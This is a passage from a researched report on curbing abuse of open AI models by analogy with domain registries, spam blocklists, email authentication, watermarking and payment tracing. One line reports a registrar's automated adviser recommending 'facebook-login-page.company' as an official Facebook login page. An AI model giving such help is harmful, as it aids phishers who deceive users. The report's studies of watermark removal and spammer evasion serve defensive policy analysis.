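| Feature of the registrar or ending | Phishing names |
|---|---|
| Software can open accounts or register names automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
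| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the ordinary price | +7% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Checks email or phone before purchase | −70% |
| Accepts bank transfers | −74% |

These are associations, and some probably reflect other differences between registrars. For example, free certificates were associated with 81% fewer phishing names, although phishers need certificates too. The researchers also compared the phishing names with about 15,400 legitimate ones. A $10 discount was still associated with about 14% higher odds that a name was malicious, and restrictions with 19% lower odds. The ordinary price and the payment methods didn't distinguish the two groups, so they seem to appeal to honest customers just as much.

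The option to buy names in bulk is part of what attracts phishers. Eighteen of the 31 registrars let customers search for many names at once, and five gave bulk discounts. Interisle estimates that phishers bought at least 27% of their names in bulk.

Registrars' checks were often weak. Most confirmed an email address, but only six confirmed a phone number. When the researchers tried to order names containing "facebook-login-page" and "office365-my-account", only two registrars stopped them. Another registrar's automated adviser recommended facebook-login-page.company for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

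How quickly a registrar suspended phishing names made almost no difference to how many it attracted. The researchers suggest that even a short-lived site can collect enough passwords to pay for itself, and names they hadn't reported to the registrars lasted about an hour on average anyway. But the study left out every name that was still working after a month, so it doesn't show whether phishers prefer registrars that never act.

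### After Freenom

Freenom, a Dutch company, ran the domain endings of five countries, including Tokelau's .tk and Mali's .ml, and gave away names under them. It could take back a free name at any time and send its visitors to other sites, including pornographic ones. In December 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued Freenom for ignoring complaints about phishing. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Freenom had stopped registering new names by early March 2023.

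Phishing under those endings fell sharply as a result. According to gHacks' *Number of new country code phishing domains dropped significantly thanks to Meta*, the monthly number of phishing names under country endings fell from 72,000 in January 2023 to just over 12,000 in April. In the data behind *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), Freenom's endings had 10,931 phishing names in 2022 and 52 in 2024, while the use of China's .cn rose.

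Phishing as a whole hardly changed, as Interisle's yearly figures show:

| | May 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks | 1,850,392 | 1,897,952 |
| Names reported for phishing | 1,124,679 | 1,117,670 |
| Names registered for the purpose | 725,520 | 878,111 |
| Attacks through subdomain providers | 302,086 | 454,948 |
| New generic endings' share of phishing names | 25% | 42% |

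The first of these years includes about three months after Freenom's collapse, so the comparison is imperfect. Interisle judged that phishers had recovered by January 2024, roughly a year after the collapse began. Some bought cheap names under new generic endings, and others turned to subdomain providers, which let customers set up sites under the provider's own domain name, usually for free.

Subdomains are a good refuge for phishers because a registry can suspend only the whole domain name, which would also take all the provider's other customers offline. The governments' briefing lists subdomains as an unregulated gap. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) explains that phishers also benefit from the provider's reputation, since company filters trust addresses ending in, say, Microsoft's windows.net. Subdomain phishing fell sharply in the year to April 2025, largely because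 phishing on Google's Blogspot dropped, then more than doubled the next year as phishers used other providers.

The number of phishing attacks of all kinds rose from 1.96 million to 4.25 million between those two years, according to the Cybercrime Information Center. Its sources also sent in nearly twice as many reports, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

The same thing had happened years earlier in China, when the registry raised the minimum price of a .cn name from about 15 cents to $10 and demanded formal documents. Spammers moved to other endings. These measures clean up one part of the name system but do little for the whole. Dave Piscitello of Interisle still thought the lawsuit worthwhile, and compared it to a boxing referee's count for a dazed fighter. A shared minimum standard, like the 2024 amendments, leaves spammers fewer alternatives, but they can still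 use country endings and subdomains.

### Piracy Shield and who should judge content

Italy's Piracy Shield acts through internet providers and covers content that ICANN's definition excludes. Under a 2023 law, owners of football broadcasting rights enter the names and numeric addresses of illegal streams on a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator. Italian internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, and neither AGCOM nor the providers check the requests first. A blocked name still exists, but Italian providers' resolvers do not look it up.

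In its first month the platform blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, and more than 40,000 sites became unreachable from Italy. On 19 October 2024 a rights holder requested a block on a domain name Google uses to deliver files. Google Drive and YouTube stopped working for several hours, and stored DNS answers prolonged the trouble into the next day.

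AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed most of it from a leaked copy, which they checked against public lookup tools. In June 2025 they found 510 working websites unrelated to streaming that the blocks still affected, including those of a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant. All but two of the cases came from blocked numeric addresses, which many sites may share or which a hosting company may pass on to a new customer. Blocking by name was much more precise, except when the name was shared, as Google's was. Of the 6,630 blocked names that the researchers could trace, 4,039 had begun pointing to at least one address that wasn't on the list.

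AGCOM also expects companies that run public resolvers to block names. Cloudflare refused, and in December 2025 AGCOM fined it about €14 million. Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet* argues that European law allows restrictions on content only if they are proportionate and come with procedural safeguards, and cites a letter from the European Commission criticising the lack of oversight. This is one case of a broader argument that companies that run the internet's infrastructure shouldn't judge content, because they can't tell who is right in a copyright dispute and their tools are crude. A registry, for example, can't remove one page and leave the rest of a site.

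AGCOM replies that infrastructure companies are already involved. Holguin's *Italy fines Cloudflare €14M for non compliance with anti piracy order* reports that about 70% of the piracy sites AGCOM targets are linked to Cloudflare, whose services help them get round other blocks, and that AGCOM says the company is technically able to comply. A court in Rome upheld the fine in mid-2026, and Cloudflare said it would appeal. EU lawmakers share AGCOM's view to some extent. According to CircleID's *Looking Ahead*, all new EU financial rules since December 2024 have provided for taking down domains.

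The reply makes a strong case that these companies should do something, since registrars already act on phishing, which is also a matter of what a page contains. But it doesn't justify Piracy Shield's design. The errors lasted so long partly because nobody checked the blocking requests and the owners of blocked sites had no list to consult. Sommese and colleagues recommend blocking only domain names, only during the match, and publishing the list immediately.

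### Could there be a registry of models?

Suspending a domain name works because each new visitor has to look it up, but a model already downloaded runs without that lookup. If a registrar suspended a model library's domain name, new users would have to get the files elsewhere, perhaps by torrent, which passes copies directly between users' computers.

Domain names still matter for some uses of models. A company that sells hosted inference through a website needs one, and so does a phisher who uses an AI tool to build a fake login page. Suspending the phisher's domain name blocks the page, whichever model wrote it.

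A model registry could do part of what a domain registry does, giving each published model an identifier and recording its maker, parent model and licence. Libraries and hosting companies could agree by contract to consult it and to withdraw any model whose entry it suspended. The INFERMAL results suggest that checking makers' contact details and limiting automatic sign-ups would deter some abusers, though they would also burden hobbyists. As with domain names, much of the abuse would probably move to libraries outside the contracts.

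But models have no equivalent of the domain name system's root, as Datysgeld pointed out, so nothing would require users to consult the registry. He thinks open models can already do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory.

Evidence would be harder to gather too. Investigators can screenshot a phishing page while it is doing harm, but they can't tell from a model file what its users will do with it. A registry could probably act with confidence only in narrow cases, such as a model that its maker advertises for fraud. If it suspended a popular general model because some people misused it, every honest business that reached the model through a participating host would lose access, much as blocking one Cloudflare address cut Italy off from more than 40,000 sites.

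## Email spam: blocklists and sender authentication

A registrar that suspends a domain name makes it unreachable for everyone, so it needs good evidence first. A mail provider decides only what reaches its own customers, so it can refuse a message without proving anything about the sender. Providers have kept spam tolerable this way for almost thirty years, although they can't stop anyone from sending it. Their methods depend on recognising senders who have misbehaved before, which is hard when a sender can change names cheaply.

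### Why anyone can write to anyone under any name

Jonathan Postel wrote the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the rules by which mail servers exchange messages, in 1982. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* describes the internet of the time as a few military sites, universities and company laboratories, with so few machines that the participants could recognise one another. Connections often failed, so Postel concentrated on getting mail through. Portland State University's course page *Email Security* adds that anyone could relay mail for anyone, which later let spammers send through strangers' machines.

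The sample sessions in the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the protocol, still show servers accepting a return address without asking for proof. In one, a computer at bar.com gives the mail server for foo.com the return address Smith@bar.com and names three recipients. The server checks only the recipients, and it turns down one of them, Green, because foo.com has no such mailbox.

An email has a return address, like the one on an envelope, and a separate From line, like the letterhead inside, which people see when they open their mail. A sender can type anything in either.

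### Shared blocklists

In the late 1990s administrators began to pool their records of the addresses that sent them spam. They needed a way for thousands of mail servers to consult a list within a second or so, and they found one in the domain name system, which already answered short questions quickly. Spamhaus, an organisation founded in 1998, runs the best-known lists, and a lookup works like this:

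1. A computer with the numeric address 192.0.2.10 connects to a mail server to deliver a message.
2. The server reverses the number, adds the blocklist's domain, and looks up 10.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org as if it were a website.
3. If the address is on a list, the reply is a code such as 127.0.0.2, which also indicates the list. If it isn't, the reply is that no such name exists.
4. The server refuses the message or counts the listing against it.

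Spamhaus lists IP addresses that its investigators have linked to spam operations, along with those of hijacked computers and home broadband connections, which rarely need to deliver mail directly. It also lists domain names.

Anyone can look up an IP address on Spamhaus's website and see why it is on the blocklist. Removal is free, and the owner of a hijacked computer can clean it up and request removal through a web form. For spam operations, Spamhaus deals with the company that supplies the address rather than with its customer, and expects the company to end the abuse before Spamhaus removes the listing. This puts pressure on the party best able to act, since a hosting company with listed addresses may lose honest customers.

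Spamhaus decides which senders to list and also rules on their appeals, which gives it a good deal of power. In 2006 an American email marketer, e360 Insight, won an $11.7 million award against it in a US court after Spamhaus stopped contesting the case. By 2011 the courts had cut the award to $3. The main check on Spamhaus is that each mail provider does its own blocking and chooses whether to use the lists. A provider whose customers keep missing wanted mail can stop using them.

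Numeric addresses don't identify senders reliably, though. Someone assigned a reused address can inherit a spammer's record. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, a single customer commonly receives 2^64 addresses, so a blocklist has to treat them all as one sender.

### Filters that read the message

A blocklist can't stop spam from an address that nobody has reported yet, so providers also examine the content of messages. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a simple filter that counts how often each word appears in known spam and in wanted mail, then uses the ratios to estimate the probability that a new message is spam.

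In a made-up example, the word "refinance" appears in 40 of every 1,000 spam messages and one of every 1,000 wanted ones, so finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 40. "Thursday" appears in 10 of every 1,000 spam messages and 50 of every 1,000 wanted ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.2. If half of all incoming mail is spam, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a message with both words has odds of 8 to 1, or about an 89% probability of being spam. The calculation treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but it works well enough to be useful.

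Spammers responded by misspelling words, putting text in images and padding messages with innocent words. Providers retrained their filters on the messages that users reported, and spammers changed their wording again. Rewording takes almost no effort, and language models have made it easier still. A fraudulent invoice may differ from a genuine one only in the account number. So providers have come to rely heavily on who sent a message, which requires sender names that others can't forge.

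### One message through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Three standards let a domain's owner show which mail is really its own, using information the owner publishes in the domain name system. Suppose a bookshop called Greenway emails a customer a receipt from orders@greenway.example.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the return address on the envelope. Greenway has published a list of the servers that may send mail for mail.greenway.example. The customer's provider looks up the list and finds the server that is delivering the receipt.
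2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. Greenway's server signed the receipt with a secret key. The provider fetches the matching public key from greenway.example and confirms that nobody has changed the signed parts.
3. DMARC compares these results with the From line. The provider asks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM belongs to the same organisation as the domain that the customer will see. One match is enough.

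The comparison in DMARC is essential, because a criminal can pass the other two checks. As Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard, point out, anyone who owns a domain can publish an SPF record for it, and a message can carry a valid signature from any domain at all. Here is how three receipts would fare:

| | Genuine | Forged | Lookalike |
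|---|---|---|---|
| From line | greenway.example | greenway.example | greenvvay.example |
| SPF | Passes for mail.greenway.example | Passes for crook.example | Passes for greenvvay.example |
| DKIM | Passes for greenway.example | Passes for crook.example | Passes for greenvvay.example |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Greenway can also publish a preference for how providers handle messages that fail. It can express no preference, ask providers to treat the messages as suspicious ("quarantine"), or say that they are not valid ("reject"). Providers don't have to comply, and they often have reasons not to, since legitimate mail can fail too. If a university forwards a Greenway receipt to a graduate, it arrives from the university's server, which isn't on Greenway's list. A mailing list that adds a footer usually breaks the signature.

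Mail from the lookalike domain passes because the domain's owner did authorise it. Herr and Levine warn that a pass implies nothing about the merit of the message or of the domain's owner. DMARC also doesn't cover the display name, so a criminal can write "Greenway Books" in front of an unrelated address. However, it does provide a secure basis for a reputation system. A provider can hold Greenway responsible for the mail that passes and ignore the forgeries, which would otherwise damage the shop's record.

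### The bulk-sender rules

For years a company could skip these standards and still reach most inboxes. That changed in February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to meet them. Yahoo gave no number for what counts as bulk, but Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the threshold at close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts subdomains together, so a company that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain for promotions meets the threshold. Google permanently treats any sender that meets it once as a bulk sender.

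The penalties depend on the fault:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Missing SPF or DKIM, a From line that matches neither, no encrypted connection, faulty address records or message format | Gmail may delay the mail, reject it or put it in the spam folder |
| Spam complaints above 0.3%, no DMARC record, no one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail, or more than 48 hours to act on an unsubscribe request | Google won't help with delivery problems |

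Google wants senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of messages and sets a limit of 0.3%. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, those rates equal five and 15 complaints. Senders who exceed the limit qualify for help again after seven consecutive days below it. The DMARC requirement is mild, because senders can meet it with a record that leaves the handling of forgeries to the receiver.

Google enforced its requirements in steps. It first returned temporary errors, which gave senders time to fix their settings, and began rejecting a share of the noncompliant mail in April 2024. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) reports that Google increased rejections in November 2025 without changing the requirements. According to *Gmail Enforcement 2025* by PowerDMARC, which sells authentication services, Yahoo and Apple announced similar requirements in 2024, and Microsoft followed in mid-2025.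 Microsoft also set its threshold at 5,000 messages a day.

Google has said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. Companies evidently set up authentication once they risked having their mail blocked, unlike the network operators whom researchers had only emailed about forged addresses. But the drop doesn't measure any change in spam, because a spammer can set up all three standards on a new domain in an afternoon.

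### What small mail servers pay

The rules gave a few companies a lot of influence over everyone's mail, much as browser makers have over web certificates. The IETF moved DMARC onto its standards track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), more than two years after Google began requiring DMARC records. A sender who disagrees with Gmail's rules has no other way to reach its more than a billion users.

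Google argues, in effect, that it is acting for its users. Its FAQ says that recipients, "not Google", determine the nature of the messages they receive, and complaint rates come from people reporting messages as spam. That is a fair argument about newsletters, but it doesn't help a small organisation that has inherited a spammer's address. According to the FAQ, only bulk senders who meet every requirement can get help with delivery, which excludes a choir that sends forty messages a week.

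In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up the mail server he had run for 23 years because the large providers kept refusing or hiding its mail, however carefully he configured it. Small servers can disappear without anyone forbidding them, and a reputation system for AI could drive out small developers in the same way.

### Cheap names and the distrust of newcomers

Email providers treat unknown senders badly because a sender with a bad reputation can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem formally, starting with an example from online support groups. A woman who had invented an eating disorder was thrown out of one group, then turned up in others with new stories. If people can escape a bad reputation this easily, members of any group have reason to suspect every newcomer.

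In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see each name's record, but players can freely take new names. Each round, some players leave and an equal number of newcomers arrive.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, everyone could cooperate if names were permanent, because others would punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives if established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

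To work out how heavy the dues must be, suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, and let *q* be the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer.

- An established player who cheats another gains 1 immediately (2 instead of 1).
- With probability 0.9 the cheat is still playing in the next round, under a new name. Nine times in ten the cheat then meets an established player, and loses 2 with probability *q*.
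- The cheat also gives up the chance to exploit a newcomer, which is worth 1 with probability *q*, one time in ten.
- The new name therefore costs 0.9 × (0.9 × 2*q* + 0.1 × *q*) = 1.71*q*.

Cheating is no longer worthwhile when 1.71*q* is at least 1, so *q* must be about 58%. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95, and true newcomers bear the loss although they have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free.

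Gmail also treats new senders more strictly. Google expects senders to increase their volume gradually, and it penalizes new bulk domains sooner than old ones. Blocking alone isn't enough, as an invented example shows. If a spammer earns $5 for every hour a domain's mail gets through, and a new domain normally costs $2, the spammer still makes $3 on a domain that is blocked after an hour.

| Invented case | Hours before blocking | Earnings | Price of name | Profit per name |
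|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow blocking | 6 | $30 | $2 | $28 |
| Fast blocking | 1 | $5 | $2 | $3 |
| Fast blocking, dearer names | 1 | $5 | $10 | −$5 |
| Fast blocking, new names may send a tenth as much | 1 | $0.50 | $2 | −$1.50 |

Fast blocking cuts the profit per domain name by almost 90%, but the spammer can use six names in the time that one used to last and still make $18, compared with $28 before. Spamming stops being profitable only when a name earns less than it costs. Actual earnings depend on sales and payments, but the comparison holds whatever the figures.

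Friedman and Resnick show that a price high enough to deter rich cheaters can also keep out poor players. If a rich player cares a hundredth as much about money as a poor player, a fee must exceed 100 units to deter the rich player from gaining 1 by cheating. A poor player who would gain only about 10 over ten rounds therefore never joins. A $50 domain name might likewise deter a student but not a well-funded fraudster.

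One proposal is to give people names that each person can get only once. A trusted intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies a name without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The intermediary knows that the person has a name but not which one, and a person who misbehaves can't get another. The scheme preserves privacy, but someone still has to check identities.

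### Which AI activity has a name attached

A reputation system can work wherever an AI model's user has to deal with someone else under a lasting name. A model library could limit how widely a new account's uploads circulate until the account has a record. A company that sells hosted inference has customers and a business name to protect. Accounts on social networks and marketplaces build up histories whether or not a model writes the posts.

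The closest parallel to email in AI is the agent, a program in which a model takes actions such as browsing or sending mail. An agent contacting a website is in much the same position as a mail server contacting Gmail. The agent's operator could sign each request and publish the key for checking the signature under its own domain, as DKIM does for mail. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group took up this idea in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests in a similar way since that year.

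The signature identifies the operator, not the model, so it works equally well for open-weight models. If someone's agent floods a booking site, the site can refuse that operator whichever model the agent runs on. Email's weaknesses also carry over. An operator can buy a new domain, or have the agent pass as a person by using an ordinary browser. If sites respond by refusing unsigned visitors, they will shut out many people too, and the few companies that filter traffic for large parts of the web would gain the kind of power Gmail has over email.

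None of this applies when a person runs a model at home and copies its answer into a letter, a school essay or a telephone script. The text arrives under the person's own name or a false one, and nothing connects it to the model. The model's output could acquire a reputation only if the text itself contained a reliable mark identifying the model.

### Whether text watermarks survive in open models

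A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. In the most common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and the program raises the scores of the tokens on it. If the green list is a quarter of the vocabulary, an ordinary passage of 200 tokens will contain about 50 green ones, give or take six. A passage is very unlikely to contain 90 by chance.

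With open weights, the user controls the program that picks the tokens and can skip this step. Researchers have therefore tried to build the pattern into the weights. One method, distillation, trains a copy of the model to imitate watermarked text. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores. It chooses among several green lists based on the text's meaning, so a paraphrase tends to trigger the same list. To detect the mark, the developer compares the text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the unmarked original.

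On an unaltered model, the method caught at least 99.9% of 200-token passages at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. After a separate model paraphrased the passages, the method still caught 91% of those from one model and 79% of those from another. Compressing the model made almost no difference to detection.

Further training does much more damage, and most users of open models start from a version that someone has trained further. Bakshi and colleagues trained marked models on a public set of instructions and answers, then tested two kinds of text, again allowing 1% false alarms:

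| Method | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| The same favoured tokens everywhere | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Random changes to some weights | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Distillation | 95.2% | 9.0% |

The method that always favours the same tokens did slightly better on answers, but other people can work out its list and avoid it.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. The researchers watermarked a model by distillation and then trained it further on mathematics or German. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on text in the subject of the new training, and to between 28% and 40% on other text. The two studies used different models and training texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but in both the watermark faded most on the kind of text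 that the new training covered.

Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, also weakens the watermark. Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models. Scharff and colleagues made their watermark more durable by mixing the model with its unmarked original at every training step, and training it until the mixture also wrote marked text. This raised detection after one common type of merging by 25 percentage points on average. Watermarks have improved since *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier ones against compression, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging and further training. Bakshi and colleagues summarise that study as finding no method that stayed detectable through such changes.

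Even when a detector catches 70% of marked texts, most of the texts it flags can be false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marked model wrote 10,000 of a million texts. The detector would flag 7,000 of those and, at a 1% false alarm rate, 9,900 of the other 990,000, so about 59% of its flags would be wrong. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their score has no fixed error rate, because typical scores vary with the source of the unmarked text.

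OpenStamp can't protect models that are already public, either, because the developer has to keep the original last layer secret. Anyone who had that layer could put it back. A person who wants unmarked text can keep using an older model, and few developers seem to be adding marks to new ones. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or other tracing methods in the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded language models of 2025, though some developers may use them without saying so.

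Even a watermark that could not be removed would identify the model, not the person using it. Spamhaus can list one spammer's address without listing the addresses next to it. But a mail provider that refused every message carrying a popular open model's watermark would mostly reject mail from people who had used the model for help with their English.

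## Spam sellers: hosting shutdowns and card payments

A mail provider that filters well protects its own customers, but spammers keep sending as long as a few messages somewhere lead to sales. In the late 2000s, researchers in California began to study spam as a business, with suppliers, running costs and customers, to find out which suppliers would be hardest to replace. People who misuse open models for money may depend on suppliers in the same way.

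### What 350 million emails earned

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) got the figures in *Spamalytics* from inside the Storm botnet. Storm's operators sent orders from a few master servers to relay machines, which passed them on to the ordinary infected computers that sent the spam. Any infected computer that others could reach from outside might become a relay, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and waited for orders to come through.

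1. A master server sent out a batch of work, consisting of a message template, a list of email addresses and a list of websites to advertise.
2. The researchers' relay replaced the websites with their own copy of the online pharmacy that Storm was promoting. It also added a code to each link, which tied every visit to a particular message.
3. The infected computers sent the messages, as they would have done anyway, and reported which ones a mail server had accepted.
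4. The copied shop let visitors fill a basket. When someone clicked "Checkout", it recorded the attempt and showed an error page, without asking for a name or card number.

The researchers discarded visits from the automated programs that security companies use to inspect links. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
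| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |
| Value of the purchases | $2,731.88 |

The pharmacy campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Revenue came to $7.86 per million messages, while the going price for sending a million was a little under $80. A spammer who hired a botnet at that price would have spent about ten times the revenue. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and paid for little beyond a few programmers.

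The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's computers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the sales come to about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. These estimates are fragile because chance alone could have produced 19 or 40 sales instead of 28, and some of the 28 buyers might not have completed their payment. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Still, the margin looked thin enough that a modest rise in costs might hurt.

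A phishing page can pay for itself within an hour or so, but a spammer selling pills needs a shop that stays online. A tenth of the visits to the pharmacy came between a week and a month after the message.

### The McColo shutdown

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images and botnet operators. Complaints about it achieved nothing for years. Then the Washington Post showed its findings to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November 2008. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, although the infected computers around the world were still running.

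Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008* (2009), a review based on the business email that Google filtered, reported a 70% drop, and Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reported about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought many of the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had rejected most botnet mail.

Clayton studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of them, the provider rejected any message sent to an address that didn't exist. These rejections had reached 900,000 on some days, and after the shutdown they fell to about 50,000 a day. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, since the shutdown had stopped many of the computers they recognised best from sending it.

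On 15 November McColo found a reseller that connected it through the European carrier Telia. Infected computers began sending spam again in the few hours before Telia cancelled the connection. The botnets had survived intact, and Spamhaus reported that their operators were already moving some controllers to Russia.

Spam had returned to its old level by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the McColo shutdown, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). It had grown by an average of 1.2% a day since the start of the year, a rate that nearly triples the volume in three months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery, although 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction.

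The shutdown had taken away a place to keep servers, but the spammers could rent another. They still had their customers and software, and they could infect more computers. Google suspected that they had also become more careful, running their botnets below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. Later shutdowns had even less effect. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after the Real Host shutdown. Defenders then turned to seizing the botnets themselves.

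Someone who sells access to a misused open model can move at least as easily as a spam seller. If a hosting company drops them, they need only another server and a copy of the weights.

### Tracing the purchases

By 2010 most spammers worked on commission. Organisations called affiliate programs ran the online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid spammers 30% to 50% of each sale. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues set out to map everything these businesses needed. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites. They identified those selling pills, imitation luxury goods or pirated software, and then placed orders.

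One of their orders began with an email from the Grum botnet on 27 October and travelled a long way:

| Part of the business | Where it was |
|---|---|
| Registrar of the shop's domain name | Russia |
| Name server | China |
| Shop's web server | Brazil |
| Payment page | Turkey |
| Seller's bank | Azerbaijan |
| Supplier of the pills | India |

The pills arrived ten days later. The researchers could see most of this trail from their own computers, but they couldn't see which bank the seller used. In a card payment, the network (usually Visa or Mastercard) moves the money from the buyer's bank to the seller's. The buyer's bank receives a number that identifies the seller's bank, but the customer doesn't normally see it. So the researchers arranged for a card issuer to give them a new prepaid Visa card for each purchase, along with the full payment records.

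Researchers placed more than 100 orders with shops advertised in spam and got payment records for 76 of the orders. Those records led to just 13 banks. Repeat orders suggested that each affiliate program used the same bank for all its shops. On that assumption, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

Domain names were concentrated too, since almost 40% of the advertised names came from one Russian registrar, NauNet. Concentration alone doesn't make a good target, though, if the business can easily go elsewhere:

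| What the seller loses | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month, on demand |
| Card payments | A small number of willing banks | Days or weeks of checks, and money withheld |

Banks are reluctant to accept risky merchants because a bank has to refund customers who dispute their charges if a shop vanishes, and the card network can fine a bank whose merchants break the rules. Banks that do accept them charge high fees and commonly hold back 10% of the merchant's revenue for three to six months. A merchant that loses its account may lose that money as well.

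The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but almost always to another on the original list, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to the banks they had identified. A few test purchases would be enough to keep the list current, and American banks could update it faster than a shop could open a new account, an advantage defenders rarely have over spammers.

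### What happened when brands complained

Card networks and brand owners soon applied much the same idea to individual shops' accounts rather than whole banks. A company whose products were being counterfeited would buy something from a shop selling the fakes and send the evidence to Visa or Mastercard. The network would identify the shop's bank and tell it to act or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also tightened its rules for banks that serve online pharmacies.

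McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs for about two years, 25 selling pills and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 went through, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. Whenever a program stopped using a merchant account, they looked at where their next purchase from it went:

| Accounts that fell out of use | Next payment at the same bank | At a different bank | No more successful purchases |
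|---|---|---|---|
| Pills, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pills, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints nearly always forced a seller to leave its bank, and all but a few of the accounts disappeared within 30 days. Pharmacies usually found another bank. Software sellers had more trouble because one large manufacturer complained about every program and went after each new account as it appeared. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later reported that all the software programs had closed.

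Two programs stayed in business by removing the complaining manufacturer's products from their shops. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, and the other software companies hadn't organised to do so.

The pharmacies tried several ways round the pressure:

- They screened customers to keep out investigators. Some telephoned buyers or asked for a scan of an identity document, which put off genuine customers too. One spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
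- They disguised their sales. At the start of the study nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the right code for the type of business. In its last two months about 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for grocery stores.
- They replaced branded pills with generic versions, so that brand owners would have less to complain about.

Some sellers also tried other payment methods, including Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin. Software sellers' attempts with PayPal and Bitcoin failed by all accounts, because most customers wanted to pay by card.

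The screening also means that some of the refused purchases may have come from shops that had spotted the researchers, not lost their banks. The small number of software accounts makes those percentages rough. McCoy and colleagues didn't measure the effect on spam, either, but their evidence that the payments were vulnerable is much stronger than any evidence from the hosting shutdowns. They concluded that occasional complaints only raise a seller's costs, and that closing a trade requires persistently pursuing every program in it.

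### Civitai and paid fake images

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, many of them adapted to produce a particular style or person. Visitors can download the models or pay to generate images on the site, using a currency called Buzz. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people were using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

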